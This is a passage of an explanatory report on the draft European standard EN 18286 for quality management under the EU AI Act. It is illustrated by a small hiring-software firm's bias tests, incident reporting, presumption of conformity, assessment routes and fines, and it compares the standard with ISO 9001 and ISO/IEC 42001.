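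The documents describing the quality management system must be in an official EU language, under version control and "written for an audience of auditors". The hiring firm may never see an auditor, because, as Smith notes, providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring software, can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A more likely reader is an official following up a complaint, perhaps years later. The Act requires providers to keep the main documents for ten years after they put the system on the market.

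Clause 5 makes top management responsible for the policy, the resources and the results. In a firm of 40 people, that means the managing director, who can delegate tasks but must assign each one to a role. These tasks include following changes in the law and keeping up with the state of the art. One employee may hold several roles.

Clause 6 covers risks to the quality management system itself, which differ from the risks of the software. For example, if the only data scientist who understands the bias tests resigns, the tests may stop, or continue without anyone noticing that they no longer work. The firm plans for this by training a second person. It also sets objectives specific enough to check whether it has met them, such as "no release without separate results for each age group".

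Clause 7 requires the firm to provide the people, equipment and time for all this. Its staff must be competent, with records to prove it, and it needs access to people who understand fundamental rights as well as software. The draft allows the firm to bring in outside experts, which helps because few firms of this size employ a discrimination lawyer. The clause also requires procedures for communicating with authorities. If an authority makes a reasoned request for the software's logs, the firm should already know who will answer and where the logs are.

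### Clause 8: from the first idea to retirement

Clause 8 covers the life cycle of each product. At inception the firm writes down the intended purpose, which here is to rank applicants for office jobs for recruiters, who read the applications and make the decision. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a busy recruiter reading only the top ten applications and rejecting everyone else.

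Under a short clause on risk management, the firm must run a risk management system throughout the product's life that aims for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft refers to a separate standard, prEN 18228, for a method the firm can use, so EN 18286 itself contains little about how to judge whether a particular risk is acceptable.

Next, the firm has to turn the law into requirements for its software. These must be complete, unambiguous, compatible with each other and possible to verify or validate. "The software must not discriminate by age" is too vague to test, so the firm writes that among qualified applicants, those aged 50 or over must be shortlisted at no less than 90% of the rate for younger ones.

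The firm chose the 90% figure itself, since neither the Act nor the draft sets one. A competitor that chose 70% might satisfy the wording of this clause equally well, although its software could still break discrimination law. The main limit of a standard for procedures is that it requires a company to set a number and keep to it, but doesn't ensure that the number is a good one.

The firm then tests the software in two ways. Verification checks whether it meets the written specifications, and validation checks whether those specifications are adequate for the intended purpose. The shortlist test is verification. For validation, the firm might have recruiters use the software on real vacancies, following the instructions for use, and see whether qualified older applicants get interviews. The software could pass verification but fail validation if recruiters look only at the first page of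 results, where few older applicants appear.

Test methods must be reproducible, and the company must keep written evidence of the results. It must finish validation before launch and repeat it afterwards at intervals it sets itself.

The draft's data management requirements cover many operations, from acquisition and labelling to retention and destruction. Labelling needs particular care in hiring software. If the firm trains its model on past hiring decisions, the label "good applicant" means "applicant whom an employer once hired". If that employer rarely hired people over 50, the model will learn to do the same. The draft doesn't forbid such labels, but the firm must define its data requirements and document how it prepares the data. A reviewer should then be able to see where the labels came from.

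For each product, the firm also writes technical documentation for auditors and authorities, and instructions for use, which are for employers. The instructions must be clear to people without a technical background. They're also the firm's main way to prevent the misuse it foresaw, for instance by telling recruiters how far down the list to read.

When the firm retires the software, it needs a procedure for destroying or archiving the data. It can't delete everything, because it may still have to prove that the software complied.

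### Annex A: asking the people at risk

Annex A describes how to consult people whose rights the software may affect. It recommends starting before design begins and continuing through testing. The firm should identify the groups that the software could harm, especially disadvantaged ones, and set aside people and money for the consultation. It should then decide what it wants to learn, give participants meaningful information about the software and tell them afterwards what came of it. If it can't reach the affected people directly, it should consider alternatives such as human rights organisations or independent experts.

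Suppose the firm talks to an organisation for older workers and to employee representatives at two of its customers. They point out that many older applicants leave dates off their CVs because they expect age discrimination. The software treats applications with missing dates as incomplete and ranks them lower. The engineers had tested for age bias using applications that included the applicant's age, so their tests would have missed the problem. The firm changes the software and adds undated CVs to the test data.

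The consultation took the firm a few weeks and revealed a fault that more testing of the same kind would not have found. But the draft doesn't require the firm to hold one. The annex is "informative", meaning that it contains no requirements, and clause 8 says only that a provider "should consider" consultation. An example in that clause calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about systems for recruiting or managing people. But an example can't create a requirement either, so a hiring firm that consults nobody can still conform.

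There is a case for leaving consultation voluntary, because a requirement for every provider would be hard to audit and some firms would do the bare minimum to meet it. But the draft calls consultation essential for uses such as hiring, so a "shall" would have been more consistent there. BSI lists consultation on fundamental rights among the subjects of the final text but does not say whether it is now mandatory.

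The annex is stricter about experiments. A firm that wants to measure the software's effects on people should first tell them about any material risks and get their express consent. A firm following this advice could not secretly test a new ranking on real applicants to see who is disadvantaged.

### Clause 9: suppliers, customers and a retrained model

Clause 9 first covers the release of the software. The firm must be able to identify each version, link it to the right documents and trace it to the businesses that received it. Without these records, the firm could not work out which employers had used a faulty version after a complaint.

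The software uses a language model from a large American company to extract work experience from CVs. The firm has only 40 people, but it must have criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance and keep the supplied component within the control of its own quality management system. The draft recommends telling suppliers about any checks the firm plans to carry out at their premises, but a company with millions of customers is unlikely to allow such a small firm to inspect it. In practice, the firm can test the model on its own data, stay on a fixed version and repeat the tests before accepting an update.

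The provisions on modifications are where the firm's preparation pays off. Every three months it retrains its ranking model on recent applications. It then runs the shortlist test on 1,000 applicants whom experienced recruiters have judged to be qualified. One spring the results look like this:

| Model | Shortlisted, under 50 (of 800) | Shortlisted, 50 or over (of 200) | Total shortlisted | Older group's rate relative to younger group's |
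|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 480 (60%) | 114 (57%) | 594 | 95% |
| Retrained | 504 (63%) | 98 (49%) | 602 | 78% |

The retrained model finds eight more qualified applicants in total, but the older group's relative rate has dropped to 78%, below the 90% limit the firm set for itself. A firm that looked only at overall performance would release the retrained model. Here, the quality manager refuses to sign the release, and the current model stays in use.

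The firm records the result, looks for the cause and finds that most of the new training data comes from one fast-growing customer whose staff are nearly all under 35. The engineers give that customer's data less weight, retrain the model and repeat all the tests, because the correction could have made something else worse. They also check whether any other product uses the same data. The firm adds a cap on the share of training data from a single employer to its data procedures, so that the fault doesn't return next quarter.

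The firm could instead have lowered the limit to 75%. The draft doesn't rule this out, but someone with access to the relevant background information must review and approve any change to a controlled document. The firm would then have a signed record showing that it relaxed its age test in the same week that a model failed it, and it might have to explain that to an authority.

The regular retraining could also be a problem, because a "substantial modification" can require a new conformity assessment, and doing one every three months would be a heavy burden. Following the Act, the draft lets the firm avoid this by describing the retraining in its technical documentation from the start, including the data, tests, limits and expected effects. A retrained model that stays within that description is treated as a planned change, but one that falls outside it needs a new review.

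Testing before release can miss problems, so the firm must also monitor the software in use. The draft requires this monitoring to be "active and systematic", so waiting for complaints is not enough. But the firm often doesn't know whom an employer interviewed or how old the applicants were. Where it can't monitor the software without the employer's help, it must include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use if they are necessary to reduce risk. For example, it might require employers to compare their shortlists by age group twice a year.

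If the firm discovers after release that a version doesn't meet its requirements, it must correct the fault and deal with the consequences, which may mean withdrawing or disabling that version. It must also inform the employers concerned and, if the software presents a risk, the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

### A serious incident

A serious incident is one that leads to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A hiring firm has most reason to worry about such a breach.

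In the autumn of 2028, a retail chain tells the firm that hardly any applicants over 55 have reached its shortlists for store managers since the last update, which had passed every test. Following the firm's incident procedure, the support team passes the message to the quality manager the same day. The quality manager opens a file, asks the chain to stop using the software and saves a copy of the model and its logs. Saving them matters because, under Article 73 of the Act, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

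The firm then investigates whether its software caused the problem. It must report immediately once it finds a reasonably plausible link, even without proof. The draft sets outer limits of two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten days where someone has died and 15 days for everything else. Under the Act, these periods run from when the provider, or where applicable the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, so the firm can't extend its deadline by investigating slowly.

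The draft leaves out one deadline that could matter here. Article 73 also applies the two-day limit to a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states. If the same update has disadvantaged older applicants in France, Poland and Spain, the firm may have two days instead of 15. A company that copied the three deadlines from the draft into its own procedure would miss this. (The final text may have corrected the omission.)

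On the third day the firm finds that the update gives extra weight to recent training courses, which experienced store managers seldom take. It sends a provisional report, as the standard allows, and completes it later. The *Reporting Template* (2025), the Commission's draft form for such reports, has a box for infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The firm enters when the incident began, when it detected the problem, when it realised that it had to report, and when the authority can expect the next report. If the investigation later clears the software, the firm can use the form to file a final report that the incident was not reportable, which makes early reporting less risky.

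According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one purpose of incident reports is to warn authorities early about harmful patterns. Odd shortlists at one retail chain might look like chance, but similar reports from three providers that use the same language model would suggest a common cause, which no single provider could easily have seen.

The firm still has to repair the software, tell its other customers, and find out why its tests missed the fault. They missed it because all 1,000 test applicants had applied for office jobs, while the sales team had been selling the software to shops. The product's actual use no longer matched its documented intended purpose, so the firm must either extend its tests or stop selling to retailers.

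### Clause 10: review and planned change

The firm must review its quality management system at planned intervals, using clear and measurable criteria. The managing director, the quality manager and the heads of product and engineering meet twice a year to do this. They look at complaints, test results, supplier problems, changes in the law and the fixes they promised at the last review. The firm keeps a record of the decisions.

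The serious incident triggers an extra review, which the draft requires whenever an investigation finds the quality management system inadequate. The failure was organisational, because nobody had to tell the quality manager when the sales team entered a new market. The firm changes its procedure so that the quality manager must check the intended purpose and the tests before the sales team can offer the software for a new type of job.

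The firm must also plan changes to its quality management system. If it later adds software that scores video interviews, it must assess whether its existing processes suit the new product. Tests for CVs won't show whether the new software makes mistakes with certain accents, for instance. The firm can keep its quality policy and incident procedure, but it will need new tests, new data procedures and people who know about speech recognition.

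### What is lighter for a small firm

Smith confirms that the draft has no separate rules for small companies, but says the drafters took some care to avoid requirements that would be unsuitable for them. According to the draft's introduction, a provider can take its size into account as long as it keeps the rigour and protection that the law requires.

The hiring firm benefits mainly from being free to choose how it meets the requirements. Its quality policy can be one page within a wider company policy. It doesn't need a quality department, and it can hire outside experts for a few days a year. If the provider is a single person, that person counts as top management.

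However, the draft ties several of the heavier duties to the risks of the AI system rather than the size of the provider, including the extent of data management, supplier selection criteria and monitoring after the sale. A firm of 40 people whose software screens half a million applicants a year therefore gets little relief on the parts that cost most. It would be hard to justify giving it more, because being wrongly rejected is no less harmful to an applicant when the provider is small.

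Article 17(2) of the Act requires quality management to be proportionate to the provider's size, but the draft's Annex ZA marks that paragraph as "not covered". A small firm that wants to do less than the standard requires must therefore rely on the Act itself. Article 63 allows at least the smallest companies to meet some parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, and Commission guidelines are to specify which parts.

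## What legal protection does following the standard give?

Suppose the hiring firm bases its quality management system on EN 18286 and launches its software in 2028. A year later a rejected applicant complains to the market surveillance authority, and an official asks the firm how it complies with the AI Act. The firm replies that it follows the cited standard and encloses its records. The official can ask more questions, but must start from the assumption that the firm meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

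### Who has to prove what

Article 40 of the Act creates this presumption of conformity. The firm must still use its records to show that it follows the standard, but the burden is then on the authority to prove a breach.

The easiest way for an authority to defeat a firm's presumption of conformity is to show that the firm didn't follow the standard. For example, a firm that has a test plan but hasn't run the tests since launch loses the presumption, because the standard requires firms to carry out their procedures as well as write them down.

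A firm can follow the standard and still break the law, though an authority will find this harder to show. The October 2025 draft's incident deadlines omit the two-day limit for a "widespread infringement". A firm that copied them would conform to the draft but not to Article 17, which requires a procedure that follows Article 73. If the final edition has the same gap, an authority could rebut the presumption on this point just by comparing the standard with the Act.

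The burden of proof matters most where the Act is vague, for instance about how often to test. The draft allows a provider to set this interval, so if the hiring firm repeats its validation once a year, an official who thinks that is too long has to explain why. The official might point out that the firm retrains its model every three months. Without the presumption, the firm would have to explain why a year is enough.

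The presumption spares a provider from having to prove its reading of "appropriate" in every dispute, but authorities can still investigate. The provider must hand over its documentation on a reasoned request, and under Article 74 an authority can demand the source code if documents and tests have not settled the matter.

A competitor that has run its own quality management system for ten years may keep it, but must show with its own evidence that the system meets all thirteen points of Article 17(1). If the evidence leaves the official in doubt, the competitor has a problem that the hiring firm would not have. The competitor can also follow only some clauses of EN 18286, because Article 40 applies to parts of standards too. For example, it might adopt the clauses on serious incidents and keep its own method for choosing suppliers. It would then have the presumption for its handling of serious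 incidents, but would have to prove that its method for choosing suppliers meets the Act's requirements.

In a 2008 decision that serves as a template for its product laws, the European Union says the presumption of conformity should encourage companies to use harmonised standards. This incentive makes sense only if companies have a choice. If EN 18286 were mandatory, a company with its own system would have to give it up, even though it may be just as good, and a text written by private standards bodies would bind everyone.

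### How far Annex ZA reaches

Annex ZA marks the limits of the presumption. The October 2025 draft has the following coverage, which the final edition may have changed:

| Provision of the Act | Covered in the draft's Annex ZA? | What this means for the hiring firm |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1): content of the quality management system | Yes, with conditions on some rows | Presumption for its procedures and responsibilities |
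| Article 11(1), first sentence: write the technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date | Yes | Presumption on timing and updates |
| Rest of Article 11: content of the technical documentation | No | It must prove that the documentation is complete |
| Article 17(2) to (4): small companies, companies with other quality systems, banks | No | It must rely on the Act itself for any relief |
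| Articles 9, 72 and 73: risk management, monitoring after the sale, serious incidents | No rows of their own | Presumption only for having the procedures that Article 17(1) requires |

The last row is easy to misread because Article 17(1) mentions all three subjects. Point (i), for example, requires the firm to have a procedure for reporting serious incidents. If the firm has a good procedure but an employee forgets to send a report, the firm has breached Article 73, and EN 18286 gives it no protection. Similarly, a firm can organise its risk management as the standard requires and still accept a risk that Article 9 doesn't allow.

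This narrow coverage follows partly from the European Commission's 2025 standardisation request, which prohibits a standard from claiming to cover a legal requirement if it merely refers readers to another standard. The draft of EN 18286 does this for risk management, so it could hardly have claimed to cover Article 9. The request also requires Annex ZA to state that the Act's definitions prevail wherever the standard defines the same term differently, so a company can't use the standard's definition to escape a duty.

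The draft covers less of Article 11, on technical documentation, than the Commission asked for. The Commission ordered no separate standard for this article and told CEN and CENELEC to cover it fully in the others, particularly the one on quality management. The draft claims to cover only one sentence of it. If no other standard covers the rest, a provider could follow every harmonised standard and still have no presumption that its documentation contains what the Act requires.

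The omission of Article 17(2) to (4) matters less, because these paragraphs mainly relieve certain companies of some of the work. Under Article 17(3), for instance, the maker of software that looks for tumours in medical scans can add the points the AI Act requires to the quality system it already needs as a medical device maker. Lawmakers have to decide who gets such relief, so these rules would be out of place in a standard.

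### Does the presumption reach Article 17 at all?

The wording of Article 40(1) doesn't fit EN 18286. High-risk AI systems that conform to a cited standard get a presumption of conformity with "the requirements set out in Section 2" of Chapter III, which contains Articles 8 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers. On a literal reading, the presumption covers only the one sentence from Article 11 in the table above.

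The paragraph is also about AI systems that conform to standards, while EN 18286 is a standard to which a company conforms.

The 2017 regulation on medical devices handles this better. It has a similar presumption for devices, and a further sentence extends it to requirements for companies, including quality management systems. The AI Act has no such sentence. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that Annex VII, the Act's procedure for assessment by a notified body, largely mirrors a module in the 2008 template. The module requires the notified body to presume that a quality system meets the legal requirements where it complies with the harmonised standard, but Annex VII omits this instruction.

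The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 amended the second paragraph of Article 40 but not the first. The second paragraph now requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together. These standards are to support a presumption of conformity with requirements or obligations in "Chapter III, Sections 2 and 3". This wording suggests that the legislators thought a presumption for Section 3 was possible. But it only instructs the Commission about future standards and doesn't itself give companies a presumption for Article 17.

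The Commission's documents are also mixed on whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. In recital 4 of the standardisation request, the Commission ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, but in recital 10 it asks for harmonised standards on Article 17 too. The October 2026 decision refers to a presumption, and the only standard it cites, EN 18286, is almost entirely about Article 17, so the Commission evidently assumes that the presumption covers that article.

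The legal basis is clearer for AI in machinery. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect Article 17, among other provisions. Until that law has its own AI standards, the Digital Omnibus gives a presumption of conformity with these requirements to high-risk systems that comply with the relevant standards cited under the AI Act. The maker of an AI safety component for an industrial press may therefore have a firmer claim to rely on EN 18286 than the hiring firm, for which the standard was written.

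The presumption most likely covers Article 17. EU courts read a provision in light of its purpose and context, and a harmonised standard on quality management would have little point without a presumption. National authorities also have little reason to contradict the Commission on this. But neither a recital nor an implementing decision can widen an article, so a court could decide otherwise. Even then, the hiring firm's records would remain good evidence that it complies. The firm would lose only the advantage that the presumption gives when the evidence is unclear. The legislators could have removed the doubt with one sentence in July 2026, but they did not.

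### Two routes to the market

Before the hiring firm may sell its software, it must complete a conformity assessment. The Act has two procedures of its own for this.

Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider does the whole assessment itself, and no outsider has to review it before launch. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to see whether the software meets Articles 8 to 15, and checks that the design process and the monitoring after the sale match the documentation. If everything is in order, it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules.

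In the Annex VII procedure, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. According to *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the application must include documents on every aspect listed in Article 17 and describe how the provider keeps the quality management system adequate and effective. The provider must also declare that it has not applied to another notified body at the same time, which stops providers from applying to several and choosing the most lenient.

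The notified body can ask for more evidence, run its own tests and, where necessary, get access to the training data. After approval, it carries out periodic audits. The provider must report planned changes to its quality management system, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment. For Annex III systems, the certificate is valid for at most four years, and the provider needs a reassessment to extend it.

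Under Annex VII, an outside auditor reviews the provider's quality management system and can refuse approval. EN 18286 is useful here because the provider and the auditor can work from the same list of requirements. Under Annex VI, nobody else checks the provider's work, so the quality management system is the main safeguard. If the hiring firm's managing director wants to launch before the bias tests are finished, only someone willing to enforce the firm's own procedures can stop the launch.

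Makers of regulated products that contain AI normally follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. The 2024 version of the Act included the AI requirements in that procedure but did not expressly add a check of the Article 17 quality management system. The Digital Omnibus adds that check and the periodic audits from Annex VII. The maker of the scan software can therefore expect its notified body to examine its AI procedures too, and has a stronger reason to follow EN 18286 than it had before July 2026.

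The same amendment allows notified bodies for medical devices and other products to assess AI under certain conditions before they are designated under the AI Act. Under recital 18, they can do this for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until January 2028. The period ends about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, so the arrangement will mainly help companies that apply early.

### Why one standard doesn't open the easier route for biometrics

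Compare the hiring firm with a company whose software searches camera footage for the faces of people on a watch list. The Act calls this remote biometric identification. Both uses are in Annex III, but Article 43 treats them differently:

| | Recruitment software | Remote biometric identification |
|---|---|---|
| Place in Annex III | Point 4 | Point 1 |
| Route without harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control | Notified body |
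| Route if the provider applies standards or common specifications that cover the requirements | Internal control | Provider chooses between internal control and a notified body |
| Effect of EN 18286 on its own | Helps to prove a sound quality management system | The same, but the company still needs a notified body |

The hiring firm must use internal control whether or not it follows any standard. It can pay a certification company for an audit, and customers might like that, but the audit has no special status under the Act. The Commission may later move recruitment software and other Annex III uses to the notified body route. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

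The biometrics company can choose internal control, and so avoid an outside assessment, only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to demonstrate that its software meets the requirements in Section 2. EN 18286 covers one sentence of that section. It doesn't specify how accurately the software must recognise faces, which data it needs for training or how a guard should check a match before acting on it. The company could therefore follow EN 18286 in full and still have applied no harmonised standard on these points.

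A lawyer might object that Article 43(1) doesn't expressly require standards for all of Section 2. It requires a notified body where harmonised standards "do not exist" or where the provider has applied only part of "the harmonised standard", but one now exists and the company has applied all of it. Article 43(3), the rule for AI in products, is stricter on its face because it expressly requires standards or common specifications "covering all requirements set out in Section 2".

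This argument should fail. The company must apply the standards "in demonstrating the compliance" of its system with Section 2, and no one can demonstrate the accuracy of face recognition with a standard on company procedures. If the lawyer were right, EN 18286 would have abolished the outside check for all biometrics on 14 October 2026, although it contains no test for biometric software. But the wording is loose enough that a company with enough money at stake might try this argument. The Commission could prevent this with a sentence in its guidelines.

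The summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online guide to the Act, also suggests that a provider needs an assessment by a notified body if it hasn't fully applied the standards or the Commission has restricted them. If the Commission has restricted a standard, the provider needs this assessment only for the restricted part. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the software, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

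The potential for harm is a weak reason to treat the two providers differently. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, which is worse than a rejected job application, but hiring software can affect far more people, and they are less likely to notice. A better reason is that requiring a notified body for every provider in Annex III would create long queues. Outside assessment also has a weakness, because the provider pays the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, note that scholars have criticised this relationship.

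### How the protection can end

A company can lose the presumption even if it changes nothing, because the Commission may restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard after a formal objection from a member state or the Parliament. The objection must include a detailed explanation, and the Commission consults experts before it decides. Companies, trade unions and civil society groups can't start this procedure themselves, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

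The missing two-day deadline shows how an objection might work. Suppose the final edition still omits it, Spain's authority discovers this when a provider reports an incident a week late, and Spain objects. Withdrawing the whole reference over one deadline would make little sense, so the Commission could keep EN 18286 in the Official Journal but exclude the clause on reporting deadlines from the presumption. The hiring firm would then keep its protection for everything else but have to prove that its incident procedure complies with the Act.

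To avoid such objections, the European Commission asked in its standardisation request for public authorities to take part at every stage of drafting. A government can get a mistake in a draft corrected without disrupting anyone, but correcting it after citation affects every company that has built its procedures on the text.

A revised edition can also end the protection. The Commission cited EN 18286:2026, so a later edition gives no presumption until the Commission cites that one. Until then, the 2026 edition keeps its legal effect, even if the experts have already corrected its mistakes. For some months, the better text could therefore differ from the one that gives protection, but a company can usually satisfy both by keeping the 2026 procedures and adding whatever is new.

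When the Commission replaces a reference, it often gives companies time to adapt. In an April decision on general product safety, the European Commission (2026) repealed an earlier decision but let it continue to apply to standards whose references were due to be withdrawn later. The hiring firm would need this time because a change in the standard might require new procedures, training and tests.

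Companies also have to keep track of which references are still valid. The European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2022) for electromagnetic compatibility includes both references that still gave a presumption and references the Commission had already withdrawn. Someone who finds a standard on such a list but doesn't read the withdrawal column could rely on protection that no longer exists.

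### What a breach can cost

A provider without a proper quality management system breaches its duties under Article 16. Once the high-risk rules apply, this can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If the hiring firm has a turnover of €6 million, it risks at most €180,000. A large software group with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million for the same breach.

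The Digital Omnibus extends the lower cap on fines to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million, this reduces the maximum fine from €15 million to €3.6 million.

Giving an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same rule for smaller companies. A firm that openly does not follow EN 18286 has to prove its compliance some other way, but one that claims to follow it and sends the authority records of tests it never ran commits an additional offence.

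Member states set the detailed rules on penalties, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. When authorities decide on a fine, they must consider how responsible the company is, given the technical and organisational measures it took. A firm that followed the standard and made an honest mistake should therefore pay less than one that had no procedures, even where the presumption doesn't apply. An authority can also order a provider to correct its software or take it off the market, and for a firm with a single product, withdrawal would probably be worse than the fine.

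National authorities will supervise the hiring firm because it uses another company's language model. If the model's developer sold its own hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can impose the €15 million or 3% fine for a breach of any applicable provision of the Act. This includes reporting an incident late, even though incident reporting is not among the duties listed in Article 16. National penalties for late reports depend on each member state's rules. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments until a company cooperates.

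### What the presumption does not affect

A provider may have to change or withdraw a high-risk AI system even if the system complies with the whole Act. Under Article 82, an authority that finds that a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must require the provider to remove that risk. The provider has broken no rule and doesn't owe a fine.

The presumption applies between providers and the authorities that enforce the AI Act, so it doesn't decide a claim for damages. The EU's new product liability directive applies to software that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. If the scan software misses a tumour because of a defect and the patient is harmed, the maker can't avoid liability by showing that it followed EN 18286. The directive has a defence for defects that result from complying with legal requirements, but a voluntary standard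 isn't a legal requirement. A good quality management system may still help the maker, because its records can show what the company tested and when.

A rejected job applicant would normally bring a discrimination claim, usually against the employer. If the applicant establishes facts that suggest age discrimination, such as shortlists with hardly anyone over 55, EU law shifts the burden of proof to the employer, which must then prove that it did not discriminate. The employer can't do this just by showing that its software supplier follows a cited standard.

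Data protection law also still applies. Suppose the hiring firm wants to test whether its software disadvantages applicants of a particular ethnic origin. The test requires sensitive personal data, and Article 4a, which the European Union added to the Act in July 2026, allows the use of such data only under strict conditions. The firm must be unable to detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. It has to show a data protection authority that it met these conditions, and following EN 18286 creates no presumption that it did.

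The firm's own records can also be used against it. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain, through the market surveillance authority, documents created under the AI Act that they need for their work. If the hiring firm relaxed its age test, an equality body investigating age discrimination could obtain the signed record of that decision.

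## Can a company rely on ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 instead?

Neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and neither covers everything in Article 17, but a company that already has a management system based on one of them can reuse much of it. Many companies that will need a quality management system under the Act already hold a certificate for some kind of management system. The best-known standard is ISO 9001, which covers quality management in general. More than a million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, a page by the American standards body ANSI. ISO/IEC 42001, which the global standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, covers the management of AI in any organisation.

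### What the two certificates show

An ISO 9001 certificate shows that an auditor found a working system for consistently delivering what customers and the law require. ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the new edition, also requires the organisation to aim for higher customer satisfaction. The requirements are generic, so a bakery and a software company can follow the same text. The certificate doesn't show whether a particular loaf or program is good. Companies certified to the 2015 edition will probably have until about September 2029 to switch to the new one, according to the certification company LRQA in *ISO 9001 publication date confirmed*.

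ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure, which makes the two easy to combine. It is for organisations that use AI as well as those that provide it, so a retail chain that buys hiring software could also get a certificate. Its Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures on topics such as data, suppliers and AI policy. The certificate shows that an auditor found that the organisation's management of AI met the standard. Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language model applications, calls the evidence on adoption thin.

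### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

According to Smith, the AI Office already saw mismatches between ISO/IEC 42001 and the final text of the Act in May 2024. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission says ISO/IEC 42001 is unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of "risk" and the overall objective of its management system differ from the Act's.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative (Bureau of Indian Standards, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System*, 2024, an identical Indian edition). By that definition, the chance that a product sells better than expected is a risk. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm includes interference with fundamental rights. This difference matters because standards for the Act have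 to protect individuals, while international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) by the JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre.

Suppose the hiring firm's software can't read the large-print layout that some partially sighted applicants use for their CVs. It misses half of their work experience and ranks them near the bottom. The software handles 500,000 applications a year, and the fault affects 1,000 of them. Employers still get good shortlists from the other 499,000, and the rejected applicants don't know what went wrong. The firm estimates a 2% chance each year of a claim or a lost customer that would cost it €100,000, which is an expected loss of €2,000 a year. Fixing the fault would cost €30,000.

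If the firm considers only its own finances, it will leave the fault alone, because the repair would take 15 years to pay for itself. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the firm to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society, which should reveal the fault, and a firm whose AI policy promises fair treatment would have to act on it. But the firm largely sets its own objectives and criteria for acceptable risk, so it could conceivably record that it accepts the fault and keep its certificate.

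Under EN 18286, the firm has to consider how likely and how severe the harm to applicants is, and the €2,000 is irrelevant. In the draft, severity depends partly on how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone and whether the system puts some groups disproportionately at risk. A firm that did not fix this fault would find it very hard to argue that it was aiming for a high level of protection for fundamental rights.

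The impact assessment makes the gap narrower than the Commission's phrase "foundational differences" suggests. But a presumption of conformity has to rest on the minimum a standard requires, because an authority can't assume that every certified firm is conscientious.

The Commission's other reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation handle AI responsibly while pursuing its own objectives. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that it governs the organisation's processes rather than the marketing of a specific system, and that it leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. Article 17 is meant to ensure that each high-risk system complies with the Act, and managing AI well in general doesn't prove that.

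Another obstacle, according to Smith, is that a harmonised standard may not let a provider pick from a list of controls. ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies leave controls out if they justify doing so. Two certified companies can therefore have different controls, and an authority couldn't tell from the certificates alone whether either has procedures for labelling data.

### The three standards side by side

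The entries for EN 18286 rely partly on the October 2025 draft.

| | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meet customer and legal requirements; raise customer satisfaction | Develop, provide or use AI responsibly | Comply with the AI Act |
| Who it is for | Any organisation | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Meaning of quality or risk | Quality: how well a product meets the requirements of customers and others | Risk: effect of uncertainty, good or bad | Quality: meeting legal requirements. Risk: probability and severity of harm |
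| May controls be left out? | No list of controls; requirements that don't apply may be left out | Yes, with reasons | No choice from a list; every applicable requirement counts |
| Incident reporting | No procedure for reports under the Act | No procedure for reports under the Act | Procedure and deadlines for serious incidents |
| Contact with authorities | No specific procedure | No specific procedure | Procedures required |
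| Continual improvement | Required | Required | Required in clause 4.1 of the draft, only recommended in clause 10.3 |
| Legal effect under the AI Act | None of its own | None of its own | Presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026 |

The last row could confuse buyers, because ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard. CEN approved the text of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) without changes on 13 March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise a certificate for "the European standard on AI management". But "EN" only means that the European bodies have adopted a text, and the Commission has not cited this one under the Act.

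### Why matching clauses are not enough

EN 18286 has two annexes for companies that already use the older standards. Annex B matches its clauses to those of ISO 9001, and Annex C does the same for ISO/IEC 42001. (In the October draft they were Annexes C and D.)

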